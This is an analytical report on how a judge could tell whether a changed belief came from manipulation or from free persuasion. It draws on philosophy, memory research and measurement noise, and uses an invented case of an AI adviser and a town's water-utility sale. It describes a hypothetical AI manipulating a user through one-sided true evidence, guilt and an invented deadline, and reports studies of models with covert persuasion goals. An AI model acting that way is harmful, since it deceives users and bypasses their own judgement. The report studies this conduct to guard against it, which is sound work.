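# How to tell whether a changed belief came from manipulation or free persuasion

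## The question, the protection and the three tests

Persuasion and manipulation can both change what a person believes, values or does. A doctor can convince a patient that a drug will help him by going through the trial results with him, or by frightening him with a story about someone who refused it and died. The patient may end up with the same belief, held just as firmly, but many people would still feel that the doctor who told the story had wronged him. It is hard to say exactly what that wrong is, and harder to detect it in a real case once the conversation is over.

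Some proposals for a world with superhuman AI (systems that outperform people at nearly every intellectual task) include a rule that would forbid anyone, human or machine, to change people's beliefs or values by manipulation, but would leave everyone free to persuade. This report calls such a rule the protection. Applying it involves an influencer, a target and a judge. The influencer is the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct may have changed a belief, and the target is the person whose belief changed. The judge, who may be a person, a panel or another system, decides whether the change violated the rule.

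The judge can excuse so much that the protection becomes worthless, or condemn so much that it forbids a good deal of ordinary behaviour. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), shows how easily the second mistake happens. If manipulation is defined as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Dressing well for a job interview would then be wrong, which few people would accept.

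### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Rational persuasion is influence that gives the target reasons and evidence she can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), adds two conditions that matter to a judge: the influencer's goals are open, and the target changes her mind only if the evidence holds up to her own scrutiny. The study uses "persuasion" alone for any influence on belief or behaviour, including manipulation. Because the protection permits persuasion and forbids manipulation, it needs the narrower sense.

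Manipulation is influence that works around or against the target's reasoning, and it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Noggle's encyclopedia entry gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by argument. He might make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, and some doubt that there is one. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a working definition that he thinks covers many cases: influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice.

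Sunstein's *Manipulation* sets out the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. Deception includes more than lying, which requires stating something one does not believe. An airline can deceive customers using only true statements if it sells a ticket for "just $199" and doesn't mention fees that bring the total to $299. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Plenty of manipulation involves no deception. For example, a teenager can nag his parents for a new phone without causing them to believe anything false.

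Coercion is the threat or use of force. Sunstein would extend the word to an employer who threatens to fire people unless they work on Saturdays. Coercion usually happens in the open, because a threat works only if the victim understands it. It also changes what people do more than what they believe. Someone who hands over her wallet at knifepoint does not come to believe that the thief deserves it, so coercion will seldom explain a changed belief.

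Writers on free will use "manipulation" to mean something far more drastic, the programming or reprogramming of most of a person's mental states, for instance by neurological engineering or brainwashing. Noggle calls this global manipulation and separates it from the ordinary kind that people meet in advertising, politics and family life. The protection would presumably cover both. But a judge would have little left to decide after learning that somebody rewired the target's brain without her consent. Ordinary cases are harder because the target listened, thought about it and changed her mind.

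Some manipulation does not change the victim's beliefs or values. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, retells a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow in which a man named Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic and the admitting officer turns him away. Smith tells the officer that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. He does so, and the police talk him down, bring him back and suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. Smith has changed what the police believe, but he has not fooled the officer, only left him with no workable way to refuse. A rule that protects beliefs and values therefore covers what Smith did to the police, while what he did to the officer falls under some other rule.

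### Proposals for a right

The idea that people have a claim against this sort of influence predates the current worry about AI. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces one version, cognitive liberty, to 2004. This is a right to control one's own cognitive processes and to think without interference, and scholars developed it in response to drugs, brain technology and surveillance. European law also provides some basis for such a claim. Article 3(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", as Douglas and Forsberg noted in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021).

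Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, has since defended such a right in his book *Protecting Minds* (2026). He argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, just as they have one against interference with their bodies. One of his arguments starts from cases in which an influence seems wrongful and contends that the right best explains why. The other starts from self-ownership, and holds that people who own themselves own their minds. The right covers some actions that alter mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. Drugging someone without her consent is the obvious example, but Douglas also includes subliminal images and loot boxes, the randomised prizes that computer games use to condition players. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short blog piece about the book, he suggests that how wrong an interference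 is may depend on how important the affected mental state is, either because many other states rest on it or because the person identifies with it. On that view, tampering with someone's trust in the scientific method is worse than tampering with her opinion of one policy.

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* sets a stricter standard. It treats the right as one to form attitudes in light of reasons, so the only fully permissible ways to influence someone's thinking are those that try to engage her ability to reason. Advertising that gives no reasons fails this standard, as does mind control.

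Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues that it is time to recognise a moral right, but sees a serious risk that a legal one would be vague and too broad. He would begin by banning the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money, on the ground that some manipulators are thieves. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, gives the moral right two separate foundations. The Kantian one is that manipulation insults a person's dignity and takes away her agency. The other, based only on welfare, is that manipulation replaces the choice of the person who probably knows most about her own life with that of an outsider who knows less.

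A ban on listed practices is easy to apply, because the judge need only check whether the influencer did the listed thing. This works for a hidden fee but much less well for a long conversation, where the influencer can find a new way to steer the target every time. The judge needs a general test for those cases.

### Why AI makes the question pressing

AI systems now hold such conversations with very large numbers of people, and some evidence shows that they can change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants either discussed a topic with a language model that had a covert goal or, in the control condition, read information cards. The model could produce manipulative behaviour when prompted, and it changed what participants believed and did. The researchers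 also review other experiments, which found AI models more persuasive than human persuaders working for a reward.

The researchers in the DeepMind study call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative", because the measure records only that people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and honest argument may have moved some of them. The judge faces the same difficulty, because a measured change of belief does not show which kind of influence produced it, even in a controlled experiment with the whole conversation on file.

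Intent is another difficulty, because people often recognise manipulation by the manipulator's purpose. Noggle describes an algorithm that tests variations of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a person used them, although nobody chose them in order to manipulate. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts, without supporting measurements, that many people will defer blindly to assistants they think are cleverer than they are.

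Rules for AI systems already assume that someone can tell persuasion from manipulation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training language models, includes a sample rule that allows influence by evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, leaves each organisation to define its own criteria for separating legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation, and to monitor interactions against them. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The article would not protect someone who was manipulated into a harmless opinion.

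### Mara and the water utility

In an invented case, Mara lives in a town whose council may sell the public water utility to a private company. At first she puts the chance that a sale would lower household bills at 30%. After discussing the question with an AI adviser for three weeks, she puts it at 83%.

The shift is large but not absurd. Mara's odds rise from 3:7 to nearly 5:1, a factor of about 11. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, that shift is warranted if what she learned was about eleven times more likely to turn up if a sale would lower bills than if it would not. Three weeks of good evidence could justify the change, but three weeks of skilled pressure could also produce it without any evidence.

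Suppose that the conversations went in one of three ways.

- **Version A.** The adviser gives Mara all the evidence it has, including whatever counts against a sale. Taken together, the evidence favours the sale.
- **Version B.** Everything in the adviser's messages is true, but the adviser selects each item because it favours the sale. Mara hears about towns where bills fell after a sale and nothing about towns where they rose.
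- **Version C.** The adviser works on her with guilt and false urgency. Its messages suggest that she is letting down her poorer neighbours by hesitating, and that the buyer will withdraw on Friday, when no such deadline exists.

Mara ends at 83% in every version, so a judge who knows only her final belief cannot tell whether she was manipulated. Finding out whether the belief is true would not help much either. Bills might fall after the manipulation in version C or rise after the fair hearing in version A, since good evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion. The judge also cannot infer manipulation from the fact that a belief looks foolish. Noggle reports Sarah Skwire's complaint about the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had called various sales practices manipulative. In her view, they inferred manipulation because consumers made choices they thought irrational,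 and so showed contempt for people poorer than themselves. A judge who opposes the sale could treat Mara the same way.

### Three tests

**The process test.** The judge asks whether the influencer changed Mara's belief by giving her reasons and evidence she could weigh, or by bypassing her reasoning or exploiting a bias. Douglas's criterion, insensitivity to reasons, is a process test, and so is the rule in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Most of the evidence is in the conversation: what the adviser's messages contained, in what order, and which of Mara's responses they exploited. Whether the sale would be good for her doesn't matter under this test.

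**The outcome test.** The judge asks whether Mara would endorse the change on idealised reflection, with more time, good conditions for thinking and more information, including knowledge of how the adviser went about it. The test draws on a common view of autonomy, on which a person's attitudes are her own if they stand up to her critical self-examination. It differs from what Akbulut and colleagues call "outcome harm", which concerns whether the change was bad for the target's interests. For example, Mara might endorse a belief that costs her money, or reject one that saves it.

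**The counterfactual test.** The judge compares what Mara believes now with a baseline, which is what she would have believed without the influence. The political theorist Robert Goodin built a version of this test into his 1980 definition of manipulation, as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of its target. Noggle explains the putative will as the decision the target would have made without the manipulation. The baseline need not match Mara's starting point. If local newspapers and council meetings would have taken her from 30% to 60% anyway, the adviser accounts for only 23 of the 53 points of change. To work that out, the judge has to know what Mara believed before the first conversation and what else reached her during the three weeks.

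## Recording the belief, the exposure and the person's prior consent

All three tests depend on facts such as what Mara believed before the adviser reached her, what its messages contained and what she had asked it to do. Three weeks later, the judge will have a reliable account of them only if somebody recorded them at the time.

### The earlier belief

If we ask Mara what she used to think, she will probably misremember it as closer to what she thinks now. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Bem and McConnell had people argue against their own position, and their attitudes moved towards what they had argued. When the participants tried to recall their original attitudes, they described the new ones, as Grady, Ditto and colleagues recount in *From Primary to Presidency* (2023).

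Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured the same error for beliefs. They asked psychology students to rate from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and kept those with fairly firm views on either side. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read about 1,900 words of one-sided argument, rated the claim again and tried to reproduce their first rating. Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' scores, so that 1 always means the firmest version of a student's original view and higher numbers mean a weaker one. Students who read a text opposing their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled having started at 3.58, so their recalled starting point had shifted about three quarters as far as their belief. A second experiment with 117 students gave nearly the same result (2.18,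 then 3.92, with a recalled start of 3.48).

Some of that error is probably ordinary forgetting. In the first experiment, students who read a text they already agreed with also recalled milder views than they had reported (2.48 recalled, 2.06 reported). But the error was about three times as large among students who read a text they disagreed with. None of the comprehension measures predicted how well students recalled their earlier belief. If Mara's memory failed in the same proportion, she would tell the judge that she started at about 70%, and her 53-point shift would look like a 13-point one.

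The pattern also holds outside the laboratory. Grady and colleagues followed 602 Americans through the 2016 presidential election, 414 of whom returned for the second survey. Their current feelings about a candidate predicted their memory of their earlier feelings better than the earlier feelings did (standardised coefficients of 0.58 and 0.37). The more confident they were in their memory, the more closely it followed their present attitude. After reading an explanation of the bias, only 24% accepted that it might have affected them. So the judge should give little weight to Mara's insistence that she always leaned towards the sale.

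Warning someone that people's memories of their past beliefs and behaviour are biased probably won't fix the bias. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023), in *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, asked 3,105 people in Germany and Austria to recall what they had thought and done about the pandemic a year earlier. Neither an explanation of the bias nor a 100-euro raffle that favoured accurate answers significantly improved recall. In a further study of 906 people, a possible bonus of 25 euros reduced the bias but did not remove it.

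Asking Mara how much she has changed is no better. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people asked this often report their current attitude instead. Mara might say that the adviser made her "much more" favourable when she only means that she is now very favourable. Graham and Coppock recommend asking for her present view and then for the view she would have held without the information. A note on the method for pollsters, *counterfactual format*, gives the example of asking respondents to rate their current confidence in vaccines, then the confidence they would have reported before the authorities announced a pause. This is the better question if nobody recorded Mara's earlier belief, but her answer still depends on her memory, which has probably shifted.

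Experimenters avoid the problem by measuring the belief before they try to change it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it before the conversation. They rated it again on the same slider straight afterwards, and those the model had persuaded rated it a third time after a corrective conversation. A judge would want all three ratings for Mara. The operator of an AI adviser could collect the first by asking users to rate their belief whenever they raise a contested question.

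The judge should ask for Mara's present view before showing her the record. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, found that people who confirmed their earlier belief before stating their current one gave a current belief closer to the old one. In a second experiment, some participants saw a false record, the opposite of what they had originally said, and 80% of them accepted it as accurate. This did not change their reported beliefs, but it means that Mara's agreement is poor evidence that a record is genuine, so the influencer should not hold the only copy.

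### How large a shift has to be

People do not always give the same answer twice, even when nobody has tried to influence them. *Self-delivered misinformation*, an experiment on witness statements, compared answers the researchers had secretly altered with answers they had left unaltered. When participants did not notice an alteration, 70% of their later answers differed from the original, but 19% of the unaltered answers also changed.

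Individual beliefs also shift in both directions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants rated their beliefs before and after seeing an AI system's response. They switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of cases, moved away from its position in 19.3%, and did not move in 22.1%. Some of the moves away may have been real reactions to the response or misreadings of it, so these figures don't measure noise alone. Still, they suggest that a judge can't infer much from one person's shift toward the influencer's position.

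Beliefs are usually recorded on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge should use the same wording both times, because the same person can give different numbers for "how likely is it that bills will fall?" and "how much do you agree that bills will fall?" Equal steps on a probability scale also do not reflect equal amounts of evidence. Going from 50% to 54% multiplies the odds by less than 1.2, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies them by more than five.

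To see how far Mara's answer must move before noise becomes a poor explanation, suppose that answers in her town average 50, with a standard deviation of 25. Suppose also that the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's answers on two occasions when nothing relevant has happened in between, is 0.8. These figures are invented, but a judge could estimate the real ones by surveying the town twice.

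The typical error in one answer is then 25 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 11 points. A shift is the difference between two answers, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times larger, about 16 points. About 95% of people whose belief has not changed will give a second answer within 31 points of their first, which is 1.96 times the typical error of a shift. Mara's 53-point shift is well outside this range, and error alone would produce a shift that large in fewer than one person in a thousand. A 25-point shift, from 30 to 55, would be within the range. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the threshold would rise to about 44 points.

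Part of any shift may also be regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually low answer is more likely than average to have answered too low, so her next answer will tend to be closer to the middle. In this example, a person who first said 30 would be expected to say 50 + 0.8 × (30 − 50) = 34 the second time, so regression to the mean would account for 4 of Mara's 53 points. This probably also happened in the first experiment by Wolfe and Williams, who had selected students with firm views. Even the students who read a text on their own side moved slightly towards the middle, from 2.06 to 2.48.

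Collecting more ratings lowers the threshold. If Mara had answered on three separate days before the conversations and three after, and the errors were independent, it would fall from 31 points to about 18.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how the case reached the judge. If a regulator screened 10,000 users whom nobody had influenced, about 500 would show shifts of more than 31 points by chance, half of them upwards. A shift just over the threshold is therefore weak evidence that Mara's belief changed if a screening found it, and stronger evidence if Mara's sister complained before anyone took measurements. Even a shift far larger than noise shows only that Mara's belief changed. To find out whether the adviser changed it, the judge needs a comparison with people the adviser did not talk to.

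### The log of what reached her

The judge also needs every message the adviser sent, in order and with dates, along with Mara's replies. A summary or a sample of the worst messages isn't enough, because influence can accumulate in steps that are each too small to notice. Suppose Mara spoke to the adviser once a day for 21 days and each conversation multiplied her odds by about 1.12. That would take her from 30% to 83% without moving her more than three points on any day, a change too small for any realistic measurement of one person to detect.

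Small steps can add up through repetition. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, participants correctly recalled 12.0% of the items they had met repeatedly and 5.9% of the others. The gap was about as wide among participants the researchers had bluntly warned. If an adviser mentions the same town with falling bills in ten conversations, it has given Mara one piece of evidence, but it may feel like more to her. A log that removes duplicates would hide the repetition.

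People exposed to persuasion tend to underestimate gradual shifts in opinion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked opinions over multi-turn conversations between people and chatbots. Participants noticed that the gap between their opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed, but they perceived much less narrowing than the researchers measured.

Ratings taken during the conversation show a judge which parts of a long log to examine. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate a claim from 0 to 100 after every message from a language model that was arguing against their initial view. Of the 84 people whose ratings they sorted into patterns, 44 barely changed their ratings. The other 40 shifted substantially in the early messages and then moved part of the way back. A judge with only a first and a last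 rating would miss that early shift and the message that preceded it. But asking Mara for a rating after every message could make her more guarded or more committed to her last answer.

The log must also cover Mara's other sources, such as the local paper and her neighbours, or the judge will credit or blame the adviser for their influence too. But a complete record of what a citizen reads and whom she talks to is surveillance, one of the things scholars of cognitive liberty set out to resist. A reasonable compromise might be for Mara to keep her own notes and decide whether to release them, while the adviser's operator deposits its messages with a third party. Her notes will have gaps, so I expect the adviser's side of the record to be far better than the rest. The judge has to remember that the missing influences were not necessarily weak.

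### What she agreed to beforehand

People sometimes ask for influence that would otherwise look wrong. A smoker may hire a coach to nag him and make him feel guilty every time he buys a packet. A student may ask a friend to argue against her thesis as hard as he can, leaving out everything in its favour. It would be odd for a protection against manipulation to forbid either. But recording only that the person consented is too coarse, because the judge needs to know what they consented to.

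In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people agreed to talk to an AI agent without knowing that it had a hidden incentive. The researchers revealed the incentive afterwards and asked participants to evaluate the advice again. Those participants had consented to a conversation, but it is hard to see how they could have consented to an aim they did not know about. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants received a general warning about AI persuasion before the conversation, and in one study others also learned the model's specific motives. As the title indicates, being forewarned helped people resist, so what Mara knew at the start may affect how far she moved as well as what she agreed to.

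A useful record of consent would therefore state the subject, the direction in which the influencer would push, the methods the person allowed, how she could call it off and when she consented. Suppose Mara had written on the first day, "I've heard the case against the sale, so give me the strongest case for it." That request would cover the selection of arguments in version B, whereas a request for help in making up her mind would not. Neither request would cover the invented Friday deadline in version C. The date matters because if she had first asked for one-sided arguments in the third week, after the adviser had already moved her to 75%, the judge would have to ask whether the adviser had also caused her to make the request.

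### What the judge is judging

The judge must decide whether to assess single messages or the whole relationship. Assessing single messages takes less work and makes it easier to say exactly what the influencer did wrong. It would catch version C, where one message contains the false deadline, but clear version B, where every message is true and any fault lies in the pattern across three weeks. Assessing the whole relationship could catch both, but a judge who adds up the nagging and occasional exaggeration in nearly every long friendship could find a violation almost anywhere. I think the judge has to look at the whole relationship in cases like version B, but should have to name the pattern and show it in the log.

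The judge also has to choose which kind of mental state to examine. Wolfe and Williams define a belief as a statement about whether a proposition is true, and separate it from an attitude, which includes how the person feels about it or whether she wishes it were so. Mara's 83% estimate is a belief about bills. Whether she wants the sale is a preference, and how much she cares about public ownership is closer to a value. The adviser could leave her estimate at 30% and still win her support for the sale by persuading her that public ownership does not matter. A judge who had recorded only the estimate would then find no change.

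Values also need their own measure of noise. In *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, participants rated norms and beliefs twice, with no persuasion about them in between. Agreement with the norms rose slightly but significantly, while agreement with the beliefs did not. A small rise in how much Mara values private enterprise could therefore be drift. The judge also could not use Bayes' rule to work out how large a change in her values the evidence warranted, as they could for the estimate of bills, because facts about other towns do not settle how much public ownership should matter to her.

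## The process test: when an influence bypasses reason

A judge with the full log of Mara's conversations can see how the adviser influenced her, but still needs to know which ways of changing a mind are manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several criteria. Each handles some cases well and gets others badly wrong, so the verdict can depend on which one the judge picks.

### Bypassing deliberation and hiding the influence

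On the simplest test, an influence is manipulative if it bypasses the target's deliberation altogether. If flashing "Drink Coke" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice really did sell more Coke, the audience would have weighed nothing, and most people would call that manipulation. Hypnosis and conditioning, as people usually imagine them, would also qualify. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle points out that popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the power of these techniques, and that the test is too narrow. Someone who is nagged or made to feel guilty still thinks about what to do, so neither tactic would count as manipulation.

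In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a broader criterion, that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This criterion fits a betting app that works out when a user feels lonely and sends her offers at those times. She reads the offers and thinks about them, but doesn't know why they arrive when they do. It also fits misdirection and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement).

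The view that manipulation must be hidden fails on guilt trips and nagging, which are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions even when the influence is obvious. That helps with Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while destroying him, but not with the teenager who nags for a phone. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also excuse too much. If Mara's adviser had announced, "I am going to make you feel guilty until you support the sale," the influence would have been open, but the guilt might still have worked.

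### Non-rational influence and trickery

Defining manipulation as any influence that works by something other than reasons fits guilt trips, but it includes too much. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, yet showing it to her doesn't seem manipulative. Neither does asking a bully to imagine being bullied, though this appeals more to feelings than to facts.

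In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the philosopher Shlomo Cohen extends the objection to speech in general. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer depending on the speaker's tone, and tone is not an argument. If all influence without argument were manipulation, nearly all speech would be manipulative. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) concludes that rational persuasion and other influence are often two aspects of the same thing. Someone applying the test could count fitting emotions as reasons, so that the photograph of the lung would pass, but would then have to say which emotions fit.

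Noggle (1996) offered a way to do that in *Manipulative Actions*. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers, each with an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should rest on true beliefs and draw her attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to push a lever away from its ideal setting. Philosophers call this the trickery account. A smoker's fear of lung disease is close to the ideal, so the photograph does not count as manipulation by this test.

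A true statement can fail the process test. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work while she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her of the layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Jill may be right to worry, but her job has nothing to do with the visit. Leaving out something relevant can also fail the test, as when a charity does not mention that most donations go to overheads.

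The judge then has to decide whose ideals to use. Noggle uses the influencer's. On his view, an astrologer who sincerely believes in horoscopes does not manipulate a client by reading her one, just as someone who repeats a falsehood he believes isn't lying. Others, including the philosopher Jason Hanna, use whichever ideals are actually correct. Both standards are hard to apply to an AI adviser, because Noggle's requires the judge to find out what the system treated as true and relevant, and Hanna's requires the judge to judge the sale correctly.

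### Pressure

Defining manipulation as trickery does not account well for pressure. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient hasn't been tricked and isn't convinced that he should take the drug, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Some philosophers therefore arrange influences on a scale of pressure, from none in rational persuasion to a great deal in coercion, with manipulation somewhere in between.

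However, the amount of pressure is not a reliable guide to whether an influence is coercive or manipulative. Cohen compares a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who offers a million dollars for them. You might find the money much harder to refuse, yet only the threat is coercion. Plenty of manipulation involves no pressure, as when someone mentions one option first because the order affects what people choose.

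Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure in his mistake account. A trickster gets the target to make a mistake in what she believes, wants or feels. Someone who applies pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement, which is also a mistake. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging, though he knows he shouldn't, fits this account well. Cohen objects with the case of a partner who wants to go camping and, halfway through the discussion, calls out to the children to ask who wants to go. They cheer, and you decide that a camping trip is better than disappointing them. You may well be right, in which case your partner has pressured you without leading you into a mistake.

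The protection covers only beliefs and values, so a judge can ignore the camping trip and the new phone. Pressure matters only when it changes someone's mind, as the guilt and urgency in version C did.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

The trickery and bypassing accounts both assume that manipulation must involve something going wrong in the target's reasoning. Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation need not interfere with people's rational capacities, by which he means their abilities to check their beliefs for consistency, weigh options against their values, adjust to new information and act on their own judgement.

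One of his examples is Jones, a candidate for president who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones doubts that God exists, but he quotes Scripture in his speeches. His plan works only because the voters can reason. They notice the quotations, conclude that he is like them and, given what they value, take that as a reason to vote for him. So Jones has manipulated them without bypassing their rational capacities.

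One could reply that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning by giving them a false premise, so Gorin constructs a case without one. Candidate Green cares only about global warming but knows she would lose if she made it central to her campaign. She asks pollsters which policies are popular, adopts them whether or not she agrees with them, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones, so Green's voters had good reasons for their choice and acted on them. In another case, a man gives a friend two months of honest advice and sound arguments so that she will believe an outrageous lie he plans to tell her. He has to leave the country before he can tell it, but she still has grounds to say that he was manipulating her all along.

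Gorin concludes that a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and will use a good reason if it works. But the targets' reasoning may not be as untouched as Gorin claims. Green's voters did not know what she mainly wanted power for, and the friend did not know why the man was being so helpful. Noggle could say that the voters and the friend were each missing a relevant fact. Even so, a judge who checked only whether each argument was sound would find nothing wrong in either case.

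Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Massimo Renzo holds a related view, that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. One way to understand tracking is to ask whether the influence would have changed if the reasons had been different. The doctor who went through the trial results with his patient passes, because different results would have produced a different conversation. The frightening story fails, because it would have worked just as well if the drug were useless.

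As Cohen quotes it, Gorin's full definition covers an influencer who does any of the following:

- thinks the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants;
- thinks she has sufficient reason, but isn't motivated by it;
- is motivated by her reason, but deliberately leads her to act on a different one;
- uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

Cohen thinks this test covers too much. A friendly pat on the shoulder may encourage a colleague without tracking any reason, and a teacher may have to give beginners a false but simple explanation before they can understand the true one. He also thinks the test misses some manipulation. Suppose Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice because it is excellent. He is about to follow the same advice himself, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice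 to hide his plans. Cohen calls this manipulative, although many people would call it tact.

It also matters which reasons the influence should track. If Mara wrongly believes that private companies always overcharge, the reasons she thinks she has conflict with the reasons she actually has, and an adviser cannot follow both.

### Careless influence

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk explains manipulation by what the manipulator fails to care about rather than what he is trying to do. In Klenk's sense, a method of influence reveals reasons if it helps the target recognise her reasons and respond to them. An influencer avoids manipulating someone only if his method reveals reasons and he would have chosen another method if it had not. Influence that fails either condition is negligent, and Klenk thinks manipulation is negligent influence.

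This account explains why a politician can be manipulative even when he gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. If he makes those arguments only because voters care about the issue, he would have used something else if it had won more votes. The account also covers people who sulk or turn on the charm without any plan, because they are consumed by getting what they want. It suits the algorithm described earlier, which keeps whatever messages increase votes for a candidate, because a judge would not have to prove that the algorithm intended anything. But a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating anyone, even if he does not care about the people who read it.

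Under Klenk's definition, a great deal of harmless behaviour is manipulation, a drawback he accepts. On his account, lovers, parents and joking friends manipulate one another, often legitimately, and whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whether the setting calls for persuasion. A judge who adopted his definition would still have to decide which settings call for persuasion. Consulting an adviser about a public question is surely one of them.

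### Ninety per cent survive, ten per cent die

Process tests often forbid exploiting cognitive biases. The usual example comes from surgery. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90% of patients survive than if she tells them that 10% die. Both statements describe the same chances, so the chances can't explain why a patient would accept the operation under one wording and refuse it under the other. Psychologists call this the framing effect. The surgeon exploits it if she knows about it and chooses her wording to push the patient toward a particular decision.

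Gorin gives a case with the frame reversed. Ms Jackson is ninety, has perhaps six months to live and demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, because other patients would benefit more, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her truthfully that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, and she turns it down. She would have kept demanding it if he had told her that 90% survive. He did not lie to her, frighten her or create the bias. But he got her to make a choice that did not fit her values, since she wants above all to extend her life and improve her health.

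Dr Rasmussin chose the wording to avoid telling the patient his opinion. This weakens the possible defence that the wording gave her information. A patient could reasonably take "10% die" as a hint that the doctor advises against the treatment, and a doctor's opinion is evidence, but he could have told her his opinion directly.

Exploiting a bias isn't always objectionable. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make the decision she would make when well. Her doctor frames the figures in a way that helps her make it. Gorin thinks this is manipulation but not wrong, because the patient is too ill to respond properly to reasons and her own values support the choice. A rule against every exploitation of a bias would forbid what the doctor did.

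Nobody can avoid framing either. The surgeon has to state the chances somehow, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices, conclude from this that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers with the case of Jones, who is riding the subway to a job interview. The train is so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The crowding excuses his accidental bumps but not the deliberate one.

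The judge should ask whether the influencer would have used the same wording if it had favoured the opposite conclusion. A surgeon who always gives the survival rate first passes this test, but one who gives survival rates for the operations she favours and death rates for the rest fails. A judge could check this without knowing the influencer's intentions, using a log that covers enough patients, or enough users of an AI adviser.

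Philosophers still disagree about which effects exploit a weakness. Noggle thinks putting healthy food at eye level is trickery, because the food's position has nothing to do with what anyone should eat. Cohen replies that a person with limited attention and a short lunch break acts sensibly when he takes the salad in front of him.

Framing also differs from leaving things out. Suppose that bills fell in seven of the ten towns that sold their water utilities. The adviser could tell Mara that bills fell in seven of the ten or that they did not fall in three of the ten, and she could work out either figure from the other. If it mentions only the seven towns, she can't work out that there were three others where bills did not fall. Version B is this kind of selection, and no rule about wording would catch it.

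### Whether there is a line at all

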